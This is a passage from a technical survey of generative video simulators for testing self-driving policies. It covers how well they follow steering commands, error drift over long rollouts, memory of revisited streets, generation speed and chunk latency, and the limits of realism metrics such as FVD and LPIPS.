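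Wang and colleagues tested 12 video models and trained all but one further on this dataset. The driving simulators received the first frame and the car's path, while the general video models received the first frame and a written description of the manoeuvre. The table compares the four driving simulators with LTX-Video 2.5, the general model with the best visual scores. The first row of the table shows the errors obtained by running the measuring program on the original rendered video.

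| Model | Forward speed error in emergency braking | Sideways speed error in lane changes | Visual rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 0.90 m/s | 0.70 m/s | – |
| DrivingWorld | 1.42 m/s | 1.31 m/s | 9 |
| Epona | 2.47 m/s | 5.27 m/s | 10 |
| GEM | 3.17 m/s | 1.97 m/s | 11 |
| Vista | 3.65 m/s | 2.33 m/s | 12 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 (description only) | 3.22 m/s | 0.93 m/s | 1 |

The driving simulators were given the correct path as input, so their errors measure how well they followed it. DrivingWorld came close to the limit of the measuring program in braking, although it ranked ninth in visual quality. Across all 12 models, visual quality was only weakly related to correct movement.

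LTX-Video 2.5 received no path, yet it had a smaller sideways error than any of the driving simulators. The dataset may be too regular to test whether a model follows a given path in lane changes. It has only three manoeuvres and four speeds, so a model trained on it can probably infer most of the movement from the description. A policy in closed loop makes small corrections that no short description covers.

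Ten of the 12 models came within 20 per cent of the original video's score for the path as a whole, so this score no longer separates the models well. They responded less well to changed conditions. Braking on a real road depends on grip as well as the command, but the bicycle model accounts only for the command. From 20 metres per second, a car needs about 25 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, and about 100 metres with 0.2, as on ice. On a score that combines the response to such changes with staying within the limits of grip, DrivingWorld reached 92 per cent of the original video's result, GEM 81 per cent, and nine of the other ten models 78 per cent or less.

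A model can stay within the limits of grip and still respond wrongly when grip changes. CogVideoX 1.5, another general model, generated physically possible accelerations more often than any other model, but ranked tenth for how accurately it matched the size of its response to changed conditions. Epona's movements changed in the right pattern as speed or grip varied, but they exceeded the grip limit more often than those of any other model.

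When a simulator receives the car's position from a separate vehicle model, as comma.ai's does, the vehicle model has to account for grip, and the simulator only has to show the resulting movement. *VehDyn* is also limited because all its scenes are computer graphics without other traffic, and its camera shows the car's body from outside, unlike a front camera.

### Steering that good drivers avoid

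A policy in training will sometimes steer towards a kerb or a parked car. Human drivers almost never do this on purpose, so driving logs contain little footage of it. A simulator trained only on such logs may replace the movement with a more familiar one. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues) shows this with Vista, which generated a safe drive when commanded to steer off the road.

*ReSim* addressed this by adding bad driving from CARLA, a simulator where crashes do no harm. One program drove well along random routes. A second chose its steering angle and speed at random, which led to collisions and trips off the road. Together they supplied 88,000 clips of about five seconds. The rest of the training data was real, with 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, a dataset with precisely recorded paths, and four million from web video. The network could thus learn from CARLA how bad steering moves a camera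 and from the real video what streets look like.

Yang and colleagues also changed the training to make the network rely more on the path. For the NAVSIM clips, they hid the path half the time so the simulator could also predict without one. For the CARLA clips, they always supplied it, because nothing in the earlier frames would show that the car was about to leave the road.

Yang and colleagues also took two thirds of the training examples, instead of half, from the noisier half of the noise range, because at low noise levels a network can restore a frame by averaging its neighbours, without learning how things move. They added a loss term that compares how the latents change in the generated and recorded video over gaps of up to four latent frames.

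They first measured the result on ordinary driving, using 540 clips from the Waymo dataset, which *ReSim* had not trained on. The score is the difference between the recorded path and the path estimated from the video, and lower is better:

| Video | No path as input | Recorded path as input |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| *ReSim* without CARLA data | 1.47 | 1.18 |
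| *ReSim* | 1.13 | 0.86 |

With the path as input, *ReSim* came much closer to real video than Vista did. Most of this improvement appeared even without the CARLA clips, so it must come from other differences, such as the underlying video model and the training method. Adding the clips improved the score further, from 1.18 to 0.86 (lower is better), even though the test contained only normal driving.

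*ReSim* scored 1.13 without the path and 0.86 with it, a surprisingly small difference. On ordinary drives, it could predict most of the movement from the earlier frames, as in Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo's experiment. A good score on such drives is therefore weak evidence of how *ReSim* responds to unexpected steering.

Yang and colleagues had no recordings of dangerous steering on real streets to compare with, so they asked people to judge the videos. *ReSim* received the most votes for both realism and following the path, ahead of Vista and of the version without CARLA data. In the published examples, *ReSim* shows the car leaving the road as commanded, while the version without CARLA data can lose the structure of the scene. The votes rank the simulators but do not measure the error in metres.

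There is less evidence that *X-World* follows its action inputs. XPeng calls its action following "strict" and illustrates it with three pairs of recorded and generated videos. In one, the simulated car turns left where the human driver turned right. In another, it changes lanes where the driver stayed in lane. These are manoeuvres that good drivers perform every day, and XPeng gives no measured path error for them.

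## Keeping a long drive stable and generating it in real time

Each frame a simulator generates becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can grow. This growth is called drift, and it can make a simulator useless after twenty seconds even if it follows every steering command. In long rollouts from an early version of *ZYT-World*, bright lights bled into their surroundings, fine textures blurred and small objects lost their shape.

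How fast drift grows depends on what the network does with flaws that are already in its input. Let *e*ₜ be the error in frame *t*, *b* the new error that each frame adds, and *a* the share of the old error that carries over:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *ae*ₜ + *b*

With *b* = 1 and a perfect starting frame, the error grows as follows:

| Share carried over | After 20 frames | After 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
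| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 33 | 2,610 |

The formula simplifies real errors to a single number, but it shows why a more accurate network is not enough. Halving *b* halves every figure in the table, but the error still grows in the same proportion. If the network corrects part of the error in its input, *a* falls below 1 and the error levels off.

Teacher forcing, the standard training method, does not teach the network to correct errors in past frames, because those frames always come from the recording. The network reaches a low loss by preserving their appearance in the frames it predicts. In a rollout, the past frames are its own predictions, so it preserves errors such as a smeared lane line too. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

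### Damaging the past frames on purpose

Goff and colleagues mix random noise into every past frame in 30 per cent of their training examples. The noise levels vary from frame to frame and cluster around one half, so the damage is severe. The network still receives a noise level of zero for these frames, as if they were clean, and the loss counts only the newest frame. To predict that frame well, the network has to rely on what the damaged frames still have in common. Rollouts are similar, because the program also labels flawed frames as clean.

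Goff and colleagues call this step essential, but their rollouts are fairly easy to keep stable because they last at most seven seconds and the extra second of later video keeps them close to the recording. Random noise also imitates a simulator's errors only crudely. It makes a frame grainy, whereas a simulator may slowly widen a lane or turn a van into a lorry in frames that look clean.

Diffusion Forcing trains the network to restore all frames of a clip at once, each from its own noise level. The causal mask hides later frames from the network. If three frames have noise levels of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, the network restores the second using the nearly clean first frame, and the third using both the first and the much noisier second. A single pass therefore trains it on past frames of very different quality.

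Unlike comma.ai's method, Diffusion Forcing gives the network the true noise level of each past frame. The network can learn to rely less on noisier frames, but in a rollout its own flawed frames are normally labelled as noise-free. *ZYT-World* rejects the method because its simulator stores only finished frames, so training on noisy ones would prepare it for an input it never receives. It uses teacher forcing first and deals with drift in a later stage. *HelloWorld* combines separate noise levels and damaged past frames with training on the simulator's own rollouts.

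Diffusion Forcing more than halved the rate of deterioration in the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, but it did not give NVIDIA a usable simulator. When NVIDIA used it to convert its whole-clip model, the vehicle detection score on generated video fell from 0.378 to 0.221, and the lane-line score fell from 0.823 to 0.775. The next training stage of *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, called Self Forcing, raised the scores to 0.400 and 0.828, slightly above those of the whole-clip model. NVIDIA attributes part of this recovery to 58,000 selected high-quality videos used only in that stage, so the figures do not isolate the effect of Self Forcing.

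### Training on the simulator's own rollouts

In Self Forcing, the simulator generates a whole clip during training, just as it would in use. It starts from a real frame, generates the first chunk, uses that chunk as input for the second, and so on. The past frames then contain the simulator's own errors, including the wide lane and the changed van.

The training program can't simply compare such a clip with the recording. After a few seconds, a perfectly plausible rollout may differ from what happened on the day, and a squared error would push the simulator back towards a blurred average. Self Forcing therefore asks whether the clip as a whole resembles real driving video. It usually measures this with distribution matching distillation, or DMD, which uses two further diffusion models:

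1. The program adds noise to the generated clip *x̂*.
2. A frozen model trained on real video, the teacher, estimates the clean clip. Call its estimate *f*_real.
3. A second model, which the program keeps training on the simulator's latest output, estimates the clean clip too. Call this estimate *f*_fake.
4. Training shifts the generated clip in the direction *f*_real − *f*_fake.

If the simulator's streets become too bright towards the end of a rollout, the teacher might estimate a brightness of 0.52 from a noisy clip and the second model 0.68 from the same clip, because each fills in the details hidden by noise with what is typical of its own training data. The difference is −0.16, so training darkens the clip. When the simulator's clips have the same statistics as real ones, the two estimates agree and the correction disappears. The teacher processes the whole clip at once, so a fault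 that appears only in the fourth second also contributes to the correction.

Generating entire clips makes each training step require a lot of computation. NVIDIA reduces this by computing weight changes for only one randomly chosen denoising step at a time and treating earlier frames as fixed inputs. The second model must also track the simulator as it changes, so Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) update it five times for every update of the simulator in *M4World*, which comes from the delivery company Meituan and two research institutions. In 10 per cent of cases they add the ordinary loss on recorded video, which reduced the decay of backgrounds in their examples.

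Under DMD, a driving simulator can improve its score by dropping unusual scenes, because DMD penalises clips that the teacher rates as unlikely but hardly penalises the simulator for leaving out things that real video contains. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* warns of a substantial loss of variety at this stage and counters it with a carefully balanced training set. *ZYT-World* instead ends its training with an adversarial stage, in which a discriminator compares the clips from all seven cameras with real ones.

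### Rollouts longer than any training clip

Self Forcing trains a simulator only on rollouts up to the length of the clips its teacher can assess. In *ZYT-World* these clips last about eight seconds, and the simulator has to extrapolate beyond that. When NVIDIA's simulator ran past its training length, it developed a new kind of fault in which parts of the scene shifted over time. NVIDIA therefore trained a second teacher on longer clips and continued Self Forcing with that teacher.

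To measure the effect, the company cut 20-second rollouts into four windows and computed the FVD of each against the same set of real clips:

| Teacher | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Long clips | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The last window scores a third better with the longer teacher than with the short one. But the video still gets worse from each window to the next, by 56, 52 and 66 points, and the error shows no sign of levelling off. With the short teacher, the last step was 151 points, twice as large as the two before it, so the longer teacher seems to have kept the decline steady instead of letting it accelerate.

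Xiaomi and Cheng et al. both train directly on long rollouts. In Xiaomi's program, the simulator continues the same drive over several training steps, and the teacher evaluates one segment at a time. Cheng et al. generate 600 frames, or one minute at 10 frames per second, and correct the simulator on each short clip as it is generated. They collected about 4,000 minute-long recordings for this. In both methods the teacher still evaluates only short stretches, so a street could change gradually over a long rollout without raising the loss, as long as each stretch looks right.

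### What the simulator keeps of the past

If the cache of keys and values kept every past frame, each new frame would take longer to generate than the last, and memory would eventually run out. Developers therefore fix the cache's size and delete the oldest entry to make room for each new one.

These windows are short. The single-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* attends to 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 16 metres. The four-camera version attends to 32 frames, and Goff and colleagues use two seconds. The simulator can no longer attend to older frames directly, but they can still influence its output because they helped shape the stored features of later frames.

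Suppose a pedestrian in a red coat walks behind a parked van and should come out two seconds later. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a separate program tracks the pedestrian's position and draws a box there, so someone will reappear in the right place, though the coat may look different. A simulator that receives only the car's movement has no such box, so once the last frame showing the pedestrian has left the cache, it has little information left for making the pedestrian reappear.

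Some systems keep the start of the rollout in the cache permanently. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* retains the first frame. In an example from *ZYT-World*, three of seven cache entries hold the opening of the drive and the other four hold the most recent 1.6 seconds. The fixed entries, known as attention sinks, help keep the picture stable, but after half a minute they show a street the car has already left.

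Xiaomi replaces most of the cache with a summary. In most of the model's temporal layers, linear attention adds information from each new frame to a fixed-size table of numbers. This cuts the memory those layers use by more than 97 per cent. The table covers the whole drive, but thousands of image patches share the same few numbers, so it can't store them all exactly. Image quality fell slightly in Xiaomi's test. FID, a single-frame score where lower is better, rose from 37.2 to 38.1.

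### Returning to the same street

If the car drives round the block and comes back, the frames from its first visit are no longer in the window. According to *ZYT-World*, the simulator then generates the street again from what it learned about streets in general. It may put a different sign on the corner and different cars along the kerb. The problem also affects tests in which the car never returns to the same place. When a developer runs two versions of a driving policy through the same junction, they take slightly different paths, and the simulator may generate a different junction for each.

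*ZYT-World* adds a second memory for this purpose. For each new latent, a program searches stored views of the area for those within 20 metres of the car's current position and 45 degrees of its heading. From these it selects three that are at least 1.5 metres apart, plus the one closest in time. The layers for the two forward-facing pinhole cameras attend to these four views, and attention between cameras carries the information to the other five.

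Training this memory requires two drives through the same scene at the same moment, which fleets almost never record, so the ZYT team generated the second drive artificially. A driving policy proposed a different safe path through a recorded scene, and a reconstruction program built a 3D model of the scene and rendered the view from that path. The rendered views served as the memory and the real recording as the target. The team produced nearly a million of these pairs. In use, however, the memory contains real camera images, which look somewhat different from the renderings used in training.

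In the published examples, the simulator with memory reproduces parked cars and the position and colour of signs better than the one without. The team says it has no separate numerical test of revisits. On 249 ordinary scenes, the version with memory came closer to the recorded video, with an LPIPS of 0.216, compared with 0.241 without memory. But this was a separately trained, slow whole-clip model, and the score covers the whole scene. A proper test would be to drive the simulator back to a marked spot after, say, 30 seconds and count how many signs and parked cars were still the same.

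*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports a related measurement over much shorter periods. Xiaomi had its generator output the outline of one described object instead of a picture. The overlap with the true outline fell from 0.67 at the reference frame to 0.55 after ten frames and 0.17 after thirty. Part of this decline may come from unpredictable movement.

For simulation, Xiaomi stores the street in a 3D model outside the video generator. A reconstruction program builds the model from the recorded drive, using small coloured blobs, and renders it from the car's new position. The generator receives this rendering as an additional input and turns it into realistic video. To prepare the generator for faulty renderings, Xiaomi trained it on some with holes, thinned-out vehicles and wrong distances. The 3D model does not degrade over time, but it contains only what the original cameras recorded.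 If the policy turns into a side street that the recorded drive never entered, the generator again has to make up the scenery.

### Twenty seconds measured, a minute shown

Santana and Hotz's rollouts of 2016 already lasted 20 seconds. Current systems generate far more detailed video for longer, but their developers have rarely measured its quality over the full length:

| System | Longest rollout shown | Longest stretch with a quality score |
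|---|---|---|
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | 20 s | 20 s |
| *ZYT-World* | 30 s | 7.2 s |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | 45 s | 211 frames |
| Cheng and colleagues | 60 s | 10 s, from the slower teacher model |

NVIDIA also reports decent quality after minutes of driving. The ZYT team states that its simulator can continue for minutes because the cache never grows, but this concerns memory use. A simulator with a fixed cache can keep generating frames for hours even if their quality is poor. The team leaves a larger study of long-term stability for later. Cheng and colleagues describe their minute-long rollouts as free of catastrophic drift. They set aside 300 minute-long recordings for testing, but their FVD of 288.7 comes from ten-second clips generated by the teacher model.

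Xiaomi reports FVD for several training methods over 211 frames on nuScenes. With one camera, Self Forcing had an FVD of 161.0, its successor Self-Forcing++ 147.6, Causal Forcing++ 126.9 and Xiaomi's own simulator 125.7. The last two are too close to separate. With six cameras, Xiaomi's simulator had an FVD of 203.8.

The same simulator had an FVD of 135.1 on clips of 21 frames, so by that measure the long clips look better than the short ones. But FID, which scores single frames, was worse on the long clips, rising from 12.1 to 25.6 with one camera and from 19.6 to 58.9 with six. One average over a long clip can therefore hide the decline, and NVIDIA's method of scoring each five-second window separately is more informative. The 30-, 45- and 60-second examples have no such scores.

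### Where the computing time goes

At 30 frames per second, eight frames cover 267 milliseconds of driving. The single-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* generates them in 118 milliseconds on one GB300, a data-centre processor. Encoding the drawing of lanes and road users takes 28 milliseconds, running the frame predictor takes 84, and decoding takes 6. Updating the cache takes another 42 but runs in parallel with the other steps. Using eight processors reduces the total only to 78 milliseconds, because the encoding hardly gets faster.

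Most of the speed comes from taking fewer denoising steps. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* needs two, compared with 15 in comma.ai's 2025 simulator. As the example with three steps showed, an ordinary diffusion model can't simply take longer steps. Distillation trains a student model to take them along the path from noise to picture. Consistency distillation trains the student to produce the same clean picture from any two neighbouring points on the teacher's path. Because neighbouring pairs cover the whole path, the student learns to reach the end from any point. Self Forcing with DMD then trains the student on its own rollouts, so the same training stage often both reduces drift and speeds up generation.

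*ZYT-World* compares three students with their 40-step teacher on 7.2-second stretches. The score in the last row measures how well the objects that a detection program found in the generated video match those it found in the recorded video.

| | Teacher, 40 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to teacher | 1 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 39.6 |
| FVD (lower is better) | 116.6 | 118.2 | 102.5 | 123.3 |
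| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| Object agreement (higher is better) | 0.712 | 0.567 | 0.574 | 0.581 |

Distillation barely worsens FVD, but it lowers object agreement by about a fifth in all three students. The drop is no larger with one step than with four, so the small number of steps is probably not the main cause. The teacher generates the whole clip at once, while the students work forwards from their own output, and this difference may matter more. The three students come from separate training runs, so small differences between them are unreliable.

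A one-step generator can be trained without a teacher. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network from scratch to turn noise into the next frames in a single pass. (The "drift" in the name doesn't refer to the growth of errors.) The network generates several candidates for each situation. The loss pulls each candidate towards the recorded future and pushes it away from the other candidates, so that they don't all collapse to the same average. It also pushes them away from the current frame, because a network that ignores the action tends to predict that nothing changes.

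DriftWorld generates more than 40 frames per second and is at least 12 times as fast as the diffusion models Lu and colleagues compared it with. They tested it on videos of robot arms, at no more than 256 by 256 pixels and usually with a fixed background. The background is harder to generate in driving video because the whole picture moves and new parts of the street constantly come into view.

Decoding also used to take a lot of time. The decoder in *ZYT-World* has 19 million weights instead of 555 million and runs about 60 times as fast as the original, but it renders text less legibly. Storing numbers as 8-bit integers and merging small operations made the ZYT simulator another 1.6 times as fast. Because the cache in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* has a fixed size, the program can also save time by recording the sequence of processor operations once and replaying it for every chunk.

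With several cameras, generation is often still slower than the drive it simulates:

| System | Cameras | Processors | Frames generated per second | Frame rate of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | 1 | 1 GB300 | 68 | 30 |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | 4 | 1 GB300 | 12 | 30 |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | 4 | 16 GB300 | 105 | 30 |
| *ZYT-World* | 7 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 1,024 × 567 pixels | 6, plus lidar | 8 A100 | 0.7 | 10 |
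| Cheng and colleagues, 224 × 400 pixels | 6, plus lidar | 8 A100 | 7 | 10 |

Cheng and colleagues' simulator generates 0.7 frames per second, so a minute of driving takes about 14 minutes to generate. This makes testing slow but does not distort the results, because a simulator can pause simulated time until the next frames are ready. Real-time speed is essential only when something outside the simulation cannot wait, such as a person at the wheel.

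### Braking in the middle of a chunk

Chunk length distorts the test no matter how fast the processor is, because the car's path cannot change until the chunk ends. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a chunk covers 267 milliseconds of driving with one camera and 533 with four.

NVIDIA considered two ways of running a policy under this restriction. In the first, the policy keeps making decisions during the chunk but receives no new pictures until the chunk ends. In the second, the policy plans a path at the start, and the car follows it until the chunk ends. NVIDIA chose the second because it keeps events in their proper order. With either method, the policy can't respond to something that first appears mid-chunk until the chunk ends.

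Suppose a child runs into the road 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the policy decides to brake the moment the child appears in a frame. On dry asphalt, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. The table gives the worst case, in which the child appears just after the path has been fixed:

| Frames generated together | Longest wait | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Speed at the child |
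|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 30 per second | 33 ms | 0.7 m | 25.7 m | stops in time |
| 1 at 5 per second (comma.ai, 2025) | 200 ms | 4.0 m | 29.0 m | 5.7 m/s |
| 8 at 30 per second (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, one camera) | 267 ms | 5.3 m | 30.3 m | 7.3 m/s |
| 4 at 10 per second (*ZYT-World*) | 400 ms | 8.0 m | 33.0 m | 9.8 m/s |
| 16 at 30 per second (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, four cameras) | 533 ms | 10.7 m | 35.7 m | 11.8 m/s |

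The same policy avoids the child in one simulator and hits the child at 42 kilometres per hour in another. On average the wait is half as long, so the result also depends on when in the chunk the child appears. Repeating the test with the chunks starting a few frames later could produce a different outcome for the same policy.

For the driving policy, the important measure is the time between chances to change course. The ZYT team calls its simulator frame-wise because it generates one latent at a time, but each latent holds four video frames. At 10 frames per second, these cover 0.4 seconds of driving, which is longer than NVIDIA's eight-frame chunk covers. Comma.ai's simulator generates single frames, but its low frame rate still leaves 0.2 seconds between chances.

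Real cars also have delays in the camera, the computer and the brakes. A tester who models these delays separately has to make sure that the chunk does not add to them. A quarter of a second matters much less for gentle lane keeping. On the earlier circle of 2,000 metres radius, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves less than a centimetre sideways in 267 milliseconds.

Shorter chunks would reduce the problem, and NVIDIA says it aims to generate one frame at a time. With a compressor that packs four frames into each latent, the shortest possible chunk at 30 frames per second lasts 133 milliseconds, during which the car travels 2.7 metres at this speed. Shorter chunks also create more boundaries, where Cheng and colleagues found visible flicker. They reduced it by feeding the last frame of each chunk back into the network as an extra input for the next chunk, which adds computation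 at every boundary.

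## Measuring how realistic generated driving video is

Most papers on driving simulators report the Fréchet video distance, one of several measures of realism. Flicker at the boundary between two chunks of video is easy to see but barely changes this score. A simulator can do well on all of the measures and still generate a street that misleads a driving policy.

### Comparing a frame with the recording

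The simplest measure is the mean squared error between the generated pixels and the recorded ones. For example, a recorded row of ten pixels might have nine of dark asphalt (0) and one of white lane line (1). If the simulator draws the line one pixel too far left, two pixels are wrong and the error is 0.2. If it leaves the line out, only one pixel is wrong and the error is 0.1, so the road without a lane line gets the better score.

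Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares image features instead. It passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and takes the network's internal values at several layers. It scales the values at each position to a standard length, squares the differences between the two pictures, and multiplies the results by weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. The score is the sum of each layer's average over all positions. Shifting a line by one pixel changes the features only slightly.

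LPIPS is an average over the whole picture, so a traffic light in the wrong colour hardly raises it. It also requires a recording of the same moment for comparison, and it scores frames one at a time, so it does not measure flicker.

### Comparing whole sets of clips

Fréchet distances need no matching recording, because they compare the statistics of many generated clips with those of many real ones. For the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), an image-recognition network called Inception turns each frame into 2,048 numbers. For the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a network called I3D, trained to recognise actions in video, does the same for a whole clip. A program then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) give the distance between the two curves as

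FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Here μ is the mean of the features and Σ their covariance, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The letters r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. With only one feature, the formula shrinks to

FD = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

If the means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for real clips and 3 for generated clips, the distance is 4 + 4 = 8. The first 4 is there because the typical generated clip differs from the typical real one, and the second because the generated clips vary too much.

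The formula uses only means and covariances. Suppose one feature is −1 when a car passes an obstacle on the left and +1 when it passes on the right, and both are equally common. The feature then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A simulator whose values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a distance of 0, even though many of its cars head straight for the obstacle. An exact match is unlikely with hundreds of features, but the formula can still miss this kind of error.

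FVD also depends more on how single frames look than on how things move. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, first warped videos slightly, which gave an FVD of 317.1. They then used a slightly weaker distortion that changed from frame to frame, and the FVD improved to 310.5 even though the picture visibly wobbled. Lee and Kim traced this to the I3D features, where differences in appearance account for more of the distance than flicker does. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a video network trained without labels, flicker accounts for more.

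FVD is still somewhat useful for judging motion. *DriveLaW* learns smooth movement from a training stage on long, low-resolution clips. Leaving out that stage raised its FVD from 81.3 to 109.3, while leaving out the high-resolution stage raised it only to 93.2. FID was 5.0 in both cases, so it did not distinguish between the two versions.

### Why FVD values from different papers rarely compare

Even two samples of real video have an FVD above zero. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance*, a 2024 paper on a related score for movement, split one dataset into two random sets and found that the distance between them approached zero only as the sets grew. On *VehDyn*, the dataset that varies speed, steering and grip separately, Wang and colleagues measured an FVD of 206.0 for the original video, so the best model's 224.0 is close to the score for real video.

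*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that even image compression settings can change FVD, and that results from different papers are not necessarily comparable. Papers also differ in the number of cameras, clip length, frame rate, resolution and the inputs their simulators receive. A simulator given the future position of every car has less to predict than one given only a first frame.

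Published scores for the same simulator can therefore be very different. In the table, the first figures for the two DriveDreamer systems come from *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025). The second figures come from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* and *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving simulators.

| Simulator | FVD in one evaluation | FVD in another |
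|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | 452.0 (128 × 192 pixels) | 340.8 (six cameras, 8 frames) |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 55.7 (256 × 448 pixels) | 127.1 (*WorldLens*) |
| *NVIDIA OmniDreams* | 24.8 (1,000 held-out clips) | 95.5 (first 5 seconds of long rollouts) |

FVD is most useful for comparing slightly different versions of one design under identical conditions, as *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* recommends. The paper also warns that the score barely changes when content repeats over time, such as when the same row of houses keeps passing the car.

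### Running a detector on generated video

A task-based check tests whether software that works on real video also works on generated video. NVIDIA ran two networks on its simulator's output. BEVFormer finds vehicles and estimates their 3D positions, and LATR finds lane lines. NVIDIA then compared their results with the boxes and lines used to generate the video. For lanes, it reported F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of true lines detected with the share of detected lines that are correct.

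*NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives these scores for three stages of training:

| Training stage | FVD (lower is better) | Geometry error between frames (lower is better) | Vehicle detection | Vehicle detection, weighted by distance error | Lane F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip at once | 26.8 | 1.83 | 0.378 | 0.240 | 0.823 |
| Frame by frame, many steps | 31.7 | 1.87 | 0.221 | 0.136 | 0.775 |
| Distilled, two steps | 24.8 | 1.90 | 0.400 | 0.255 | 0.828 |

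Surprisingly, the fastest model scored best on FVD and on every detection measure. Distillation trains a student to match a whole-clip teacher, so distillation alone should not produce a student that beats such a model. One likely reason, which NVIDIA also mentions, is that the last stage used a high-quality selection of the training videos. Training on its own rollouts explains why the student recovered from the poor middle stage, but not why it outscored the whole-clip model.

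The training objective may also have raised the detection score, because distribution matching distillation favours typical scenes over unusual ones, and a typical, clearly drawn car is easy to detect. In thick fog, a realistic car would be barely visible, but one that stands out sharply would score higher. NVIDIA's comparison does not include scores for the original recordings, which would show whether this happened.

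The distilled model was worst on one measure, the geometry error between frames. When a camera moves past a fixed object, the object's position in one frame limits its position in the next to a line, and the error is how far points fall from that line. The differences are small, but they contradict the accompanying text, which lists this measure among the model's strengths.

Liang and colleagues applied detectors trained on real data to six multi-camera simulators. Higher is better in every column except FVD. The last row gives the benchmark's "empirical maximum", apparently the score on real video.

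| Simulator | FVD | Object detection | Object tracking | Map of the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58.1 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 35.6 |
| OpenDWM | 90.4 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127.1 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 33.6 |
| X-Scene | 179.7 | 29.9 | 8.8 | 27.2 |
| DreamForge | 189.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 | 30.3 |
| MagicDrive | 222.0 | 22.4 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| Empirical maximum | – | 44.7 | 36.3 | 40.6 |

FVD and object detection rank the simulators in the same order except for OpenDWM, which has the second-best FVD but the worst detection score. Liang and colleagues suspect this is because OpenDWM was trained on several datasets, which may have made its video look less like the dataset they used for testing. If so, the low score reflects the detector's limits as much as the simulator's, because a detector trained on one set of streets can also fail on real video from elsewhere. The two simulators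 with the best detection scores also had an advantage, since they receive real frames as input.

The best simulator reaches 87 per cent of the maximum score for the road map, 74 per cent for detection and only 42 per cent for tracking. Tracking requires each car to stay recognisable from one frame to the next, so the generated video seems to be much more realistic in individual frames than across a sequence.

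### Results on nuScenes

Most papers report FID and FVD on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. Researchers usually test on 150 of these scenes. The most recent results come from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, published in November 2026. The clip length and resolution for *DriveLaW*, and the resolution for Xiaomi, are those used in training.

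| Simulator | Cameras | Frames | Resolution | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista (2024) | 1 | 25 | 576 × 1,024 | 6.9 | 89.4 |
| *DriveLaW* (2025) | 1 | 25 | 704 × 1,280 | 4.6 | 81.3 |
| Xiaomi (2026) | 1 | 21 | 480p and 540p | 12.1 | 135.1 |
| Xiaomi (2026) | 6 | 21 | 480p and 540p | 19.6 | 171.7 |
| Xiaomi (2026) | 1 | 211 | 480p and 540p | 25.6 | 125.7 |
| Xiaomi (2026) | 6 | 211 | 480p and 540p | 58.9 | 203.8 |

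Xiaomi's simulator, the newest system, has a worse FVD on short clips than Vista, which is two years older. Xiaomi's simulator runs in two denoising steps and handles up to seven cameras, but short-clip FVD doesn't measure either.

No system clearly has the best FVD. *DriveLaW* reports the best result among single-camera systems, but the 2025 survey lists an FVD of 14.9 at 360 by 640 pixels for MiLA, which also receives information about the scene's layout. Large gaps are still informative. DriveGAN, the 2021 simulator, has an FVD of 502.3 in *DriveLaW*'s comparison, and differences in how the systems were tested are unlikely to account for all of the improvement since then.

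### How people rate the videos

Liang and colleagues also had ten people rate generated videos from 1 to 10. Two groups scored every video independently and reviewed any they disagreed on. Average scores were between 2 and 3. OpenDWM scored highest for realism, at 2.76, although the object detector did worse on its videos than on any other model's. People and detectors evidently respond to different features of an image.

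The raters saw each video next to a depth map, a map of object types and the 3D boxes, which makes errors easier to find than in ordinary viewing. They rated only generated video, so there are no ratings of real recordings on the same scale for comparison. A blind test that mixed real and generated clips would provide them.

People's judgements of movement agree fairly well with measurements. Wang and colleagues asked 50 people to score how vehicles moved in videos from their 12 models, and those scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured vehicle-dynamics score.

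### What goes wrong in the picture

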